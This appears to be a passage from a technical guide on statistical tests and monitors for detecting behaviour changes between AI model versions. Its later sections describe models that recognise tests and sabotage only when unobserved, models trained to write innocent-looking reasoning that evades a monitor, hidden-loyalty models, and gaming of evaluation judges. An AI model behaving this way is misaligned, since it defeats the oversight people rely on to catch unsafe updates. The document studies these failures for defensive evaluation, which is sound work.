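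This monitor compares new texts with a fixed set of earlier ones, so it doesn't need a reference model running alongside. In the experiments, as few as 30 earlier texts were enough. When the change affected only a few features that were easy to describe, the fastest version used a language model to propose the features to bet on. The monitor's guarantee is weaker than the one Ville's inequality gives. A threshold of 20 ensures only that the average wait from a restart to a false alarm is at least 20 observations, and even this holds only approximately when the set of earlier texts is small. A service that checks thousands of transcripts a day would need a threshold in the thousands to avoid several false alarms a day.

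## Checking a learned summary

You can tell from the formula for an average which differences it ignores. A trained classifier, kernel or betting network is fitted to data, so an evaluator has to test what it responds to. Before relying on such a summary, she should check how often it raises false alarms, how small a change it can detect, whether it responds to the behaviour itself, and whether it predicts what the model does in use. She should also expect it to become less reliable once developers use it to train or choose models.

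### False alarms from using the same data twice

Testing many behaviours without a correction makes false alarms more likely, and learning a summary adds to the risk because it involves choosing among far more formulas than there are behaviours. If each of 37 scores can have any weight, the weighted sum that best separates two versions of a model in the sample will typically differ between them by about six standard errors, even when nothing has changed. Testing that sum on the same data, with the usual threshold of about two standard errors, would raise a false alarm almost every time.

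*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (Kübler et al., 2020) demonstrates the error of learning and testing on the same data. It uses two distributions that differ only in the average of the fourth power. Several tests were given kernels that compare only the averages of the first three powers, so no valid test could report a difference more than 5% of the time. The test that reused its data exceeded that rate because it had fitted random variation in the sample.

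Holding out data prevents this error but reduces statistical power, and the best split depends on the problem. When Kübler and colleagues had only one kernel, any results they set aside for training were wasted. With six kernels to combine, they missed many differences whether they trained on 10% of the data or 80%.

They also showed how to avoid splitting when the learned formula is a weighted sum of statistics that jointly follow a bell curve. The distribution of the best sum is then known, so the evaluator can raise the threshold accordingly. For 37 statistics with unrestricted weights, the threshold rises from about 2 standard errors to 7.2. A refined version, which uses the fact that a squared MMD can't be negative, had at least as much power as every split they tried. However, it requires a faster but noisier estimate of the MMD, and it doesn't cover neural networks.

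Held-out data must also be separate from the training data. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes how medical researchers assigned recordings at random to training and test sets, so that both contained recordings of the same patients. The classifiers could recognise the patients instead of the disease, which made their error rates look far too low. This can also happen in an audit where each model gets different scenarios. A classifier might learn that conversations about a certain warehouse came from the old model, then recognise the warehouse in the held-out transcripts. Keeping all transcripts from a scenario on the same side of the split prevents this, provided the evaluator also shuffles labels by whole scenarios.

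As with the single-neuron test described earlier, an evaluator who retrains after every shuffle of the labels doesn't need to hold data back. Training can fit chance patterns in the shuffled labels as easily as in the real ones, so the threshold rises by the right amount. For each shuffle, she has to repeat every choice that depended on the labels, including the classifier's settings. If one training run takes five minutes, a thousand take about three and a half days.

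*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes retraining the classifier after each shuffle of the labels from the faster method of training once and shuffling only the held-out labels. The faster method tests whether one trained classifier beats chance, while retraining tests whether the whole procedure can learn any difference. With large samples, the two should give similar results.

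*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, April 2026) describes a test that uses every result for both training and testing. The test divides the data into five parts, trains a classifier on four and applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as test data. The statistic $T$ is the classifier's AUC, which is ½ when the classifier can't tell the two samples apart.

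Any two of the five classifiers share most of their training data, so their results aren't independent. Chen and Lei proved that an ordinary bell-curve threshold is still valid for large samples if the training is stable, which roughly means that replacing one of $n$ training examples changes the classifier's outputs by less than $1/\sqrt n$. At each of three sample sizes, they ran 500 simulations in which there was no real difference, and the false-alarm rate was between 3.6% and 5.2%. The test also detected real differences more often than one that trained on half of the data and tested on the other half.

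It can also state how large a difference the data support. The evaluator chooses a tolerance, and the test reports a difference only if the AUC exceeds ½ by more than that. The smallest tolerance at which a 5% test reports nothing is

$$\delta_{\min}=T-\tfrac12-1.645\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of $T$. For Models A and B from the running example, the best possible AUC is 0.626. With 500 transcripts from each model and a perfect classifier, $\delta_{\min}$ would be about 0.11, so the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the true excess over ½ is at least that large.

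Chen and Lei designed the test to check whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match real labels, and their false-alarm simulations used logistic regression. A large neural network trained on transcripts may be less stable. An evaluator can check this by running the whole procedure on many pairs of samples from the reference model and measuring how often it raises a false alarm. With 500 pairs, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1 percentage point. With 24 pairs, it is more than 4 points, which is too large to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate.

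### Detecting a change of known size

A test that never reports a difference has no false alarms, so the evaluator also needs to check that it detects real changes. Grossi and colleagues did this in their physics comparisons by using alterations of known size. Kaplan applied the same idea to language models in October 2026. Kaplan's summary is a simple rate, but the procedure also works for learned statistics.

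Kaplan fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Only Qwen can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data, called the dose, from 0% to 100%, and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. One set of 30 questions tested self-interest, which is whether the model seeks resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third set contained 35 harmful requests. A larger model labelled each answer as aligned or not, and the summary was the share of aligned answers.

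To test for false alarms, every question was put twice to each of 40 combinations of model and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two samples differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The interval excluded zero in one case for one of the other two sets of questions, and in no cases for the other.

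Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In percentage points, the results were:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% dose and 0% dose | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% dose and 0% dose | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% dose and unmodified model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

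Qwen with reasoning gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers vary little and small changes are easier to detect. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help only slightly, because the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability.

As mentioned earlier, reasoning hid much of the effect of the harmful advice. The next table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points relative to the 0% dose:

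| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At the 75% dose, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the change from 21 points to 5. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies, so the good answers were not concealing misaligned reasoning. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without it. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The study used two small models and mostly one training run per dose, so the dose at which the change appears may differ in other models.

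The unchanged overall score mentioned earlier came from a preliminary run with reasoning on, in which Kaplan tested seven dimensions of behaviour with only 47 questions. At the 100% dose, the overall share of aligned answers changed by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline. If all seven dimensions had equal weight and the other five had stayed the same, the overall score would have fallen by 4.9 points, which is within the interval. Averaging made the change too small to detect in this run.

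Kaplan chose these two dimensions because they moved the most, so their measured changes were probably too large. The main experiments used new questions for both, which protects against selection as held-out data does. On these questions, self-interest fell by 12 points instead of 18.

When a test finds no difference, the evaluator should say how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. With reasoning on, the interval for the 75% dose was −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a change of more than 2.9 points in either direction is unlikely. With reasoning off, the interval for the 25% dose was −9.2 to +0.3. That result was also not significant, but a fall of 9 points is still plausible, and the steady decline at higher doses suggests the effect is real.

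*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports limits of this kind for the opposite reason. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter would be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a limit calculated from the data rules out larger effects but doesn't establish that two versions are equivalent. To establish equivalence, the evaluator has to decide before the test how large a change is acceptable. Kaplan's reference value of 5 points was not fixed in advance, so the results can only rule out larger effects.

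*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also notes that changes within the limits can accumulate. Ten updates that each stay within 3 points of the previous version could move a model by 30 points, so it makes sense to also compare every new version with the same early one.

### From planted changes to unknown failures

Kaplan's doses show that the questions detect drift caused by harmful advice. A failure that nobody planted could be much harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow topics. The models' internal activations revealed the topic even on unrelated text. These traces were probably much stronger than those left by ordinary training on varied data, so a method that finds them could fail on a normal update. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when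 training such test models.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily it can be found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it doesn't admit to when asked. Their automated investigator was more successful with models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than with models that learned it from demonstrations. A single detection rate for planted behaviours therefore depends on the mix of planting methods. An evaluator should report the rate for each method and keep at least one method secret from the people who develop the summary.

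### Behaviour or shortcut

A classifier that distinguishes two models may rely on the length or format of their answers, which can change without affecting safety. A matched control, which is a model that went through the same process without the suspected cause, helps to separate these differences from those that matter for safety. For example, Kaplan's 0% dose model had the same amount of fine-tuning on the same questions, but with only correct answers.

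In Kaplan's study, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests with reasoning off fell by 31 percentage points in the control, which was trained only on correct medical advice. An evaluator who compared the models trained on harmful answers only with the unmodified model would have attributed that drop to the harmful answers too.

Kaplan also tracked the models' internal activations along a direction associated with power-seeking. This reading rose steadily with the dose of harmful answers. But training on correct advice had already moved it about twice as far as the harmful answers then did, and had not made the model's behaviour on self-interest worse. Without that control, the reading would have shown only that the model had been fine-tuned.

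An evaluator who can't train a control can instead compare only answers of similar length to the same prompt and check whether the difference remains. This can remove real differences, because some behaviours change the length of an answer. Refusals are usually short, so matching on length could hide a real fall in the refusal rate.

Removing features is another check. A classifier that is 70% accurate with all features, 69% with answer length alone, and 52% without length is mostly detecting length. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) provides a formal test of whether a set of features matters, and uses shuffled data to choose a split that controls false alarms. Even if accuracy stays high without length, the classifier may still be detecting it indirectly through the number of paragraphs or quotations.

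Reading the transcripts with the highest and lowest classifier scores can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to remove. The reader should see them unscored and mixed with random transcripts, then write down what seems to distinguish them. That description is only a hypothesis, because people and AI models readily see patterns in a few striking examples.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (November 2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues measured how often such hypotheses are wrong. They had AI agents look for patterns in other models' output, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For agents that relied on their own judgement, the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real) was between 40% and nearly 100%.

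Their first remedy is to spend half of the queries on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them. Each test gives an e-value, which measures evidence in the same way as the gambler's wealth in a betting test. The procedure sorts the e-values and accepts the top $k$ patterns, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$\frac{k\,E_{(k)}}{K}\ge\frac1\alpha.$$

Here $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value, $K$ is the maximum number of patterns the agent may propose, and $\alpha$ is the permitted false discovery rate. With $K=20$ and $\alpha=10\%$, a single pattern needs an e-value of 200. If ten patterns have strong evidence, each needs an e-value of only 20, because one false pattern among ten is within the permitted rate.

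This lowered the average false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of that loss with DISCO, a method that uses the number of patterns the agent tested instead of a maximum set in advance. To preserve the guarantee, the part of the system that chooses the next pattern normally receives only the range each e-value falls in, not the target model's answers. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

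A replicated pattern can still be a shortcut. The tasks were about word counts, hedging and properties of images, so many of the true discoveries had nothing to do with safety. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may hold only for the way the agent wrote its prompts. An evaluator who finds that an updated model "hides failed tests from users" should therefore replicate the finding with prompts from a different source and have people check that the transcripts show this behaviour.

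### Predicting behaviour in use

A summary can pass all these checks and still describe only how a model behaves in tests. In July 2026, Williams and colleagues published one of the most direct comparisons of predicted and real behaviour, based on the simulated ChatGPT conversations described earlier.

They registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, but before looking at the real rates, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions.

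| Registered hypothesis | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| The simulation predicts rates better than assuming they stay the same | No support (p = 0.66) |
| The simulation predicts rates better than OpenAI's set of difficult prompts | p = 0.047, after corrections made with the outcomes known |
| No new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies | None found |

Williams and colleagues corrected errors after seeing the real rates, which weakens the second result as confirmation. They report that the corrections made both comparisons harder for their method. The third result assumes that their audit finds every new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies.

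The simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Three of the prompts' six failures were ties, because the prompts produced no extremist content from any version. Of the other ten changes, the simulation predicted nine correctly and the prompts seven.

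One of the remaining failures shows why a score on difficult prompts can mislead. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the real rate of answers that assist violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, but the failure rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. OpenAI had chosen those prompts because earlier models failed on them, so they represent only a small and unusual part of real use.

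The simulation's largest error, a factor of 21, came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulation. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They used the same AI judge for the predicted and the real rates, so the comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that the judge misses in both.

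Outside evaluators usually can't get a company's recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They still correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour.

Agents are harder to simulate because they read and change files. In a separate experiment on programming tasks at OpenAI, another AI model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. A detector model compared pairs of real and simulated runs and mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly chance, when the imitator had access to the original run, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. But the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the imitator to fool this detector, so a different detector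 might do better.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises tests can defeat any behavioural summary. Suppose it behaves like a safe model whenever it notices a test, and sabotages some of its tasks otherwise. If it notices every test, its test transcripts have the same distribution as those of the safe model, so neither a better classifier nor more transcripts would help. If it misses 1% of the tests and sabotages 10% of its tasks in real use, it sabotages 0.1% of test runs, and the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

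Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own runs came from tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It could often recognise a test from its format alone, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The model's own reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. All the measures of test recognition for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real use.

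Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Kaplan cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Kaplan's own questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, but the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. This is good evidence that test recognition didn't hide the drift in that study.

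It is not evidence about models that deliberately conceal their behaviour, which researchers have produced in other experiments. Kaplan describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could make it behave in the test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations. An outside evaluator can't do that through an API, so her best option is to use prompts that are hard to distinguish from real use.

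### Using the summary as a target

A good summary can become misleading if developers train a model to score better on it or release whichever version scores best.

Choosing the version with the best score biases that score, even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that all sabotage 10% of their tasks, and tests each on 500 independent transcripts. The lowest measured rate will be about 7.5% on average, because the developer has selected the luckiest result. Testing the chosen version again on new transcripts removes this bias.

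New transcripts don't help if irrelevant features can raise the summary score. Suppose the model versions differ in how often they misbehave and, independently, in how much their style raises the judge's score. If both affect the score equally, on average half of the winner's advantage comes from style, and the winner will keep that half in every new test with the same judge.

Training is a more powerful form of selection, because it searches for any change to the model that improves the score. In the running example, a developer might train a model to reduce the share of transcripts with at least one flag. Moving from Model A to Model B lowers that share from 19% to 10%, so training could favour the change. The model would still sabotage 10% of its tasks, but it would now lie every time it did.

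Experiments provide direct evidence that training against a check can hide misbehaviour from it. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Kaplan summarises, training penalised a model whenever a second model detected misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. The first model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving. After MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a misaligned model further on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that stronger training against confessing made hidden behaviours harder for their investigator to find.

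None of these experiments used a learned two-sample statistic as the target. But a model could probably be trained to game one, since developers have long trained image generators to fool a classifier or reduce an MMD. Matching the whole distribution of a safe model's scores is harder than improving an average, and it would rule out the move from A to B if the safe model behaved like A. The model could still change on prompts outside the test and in behaviours that the judge doesn't score.

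Developers can limit the damage by keeping a second set of prompts, with a different judge, that they never use for training or for choosing between versions. If the score they train on keeps improving while the score on the second set stays the same, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first judge. Each release decision based on the second score also selects for versions that happen to do well on it, so developers need to replace those prompts from time to time.
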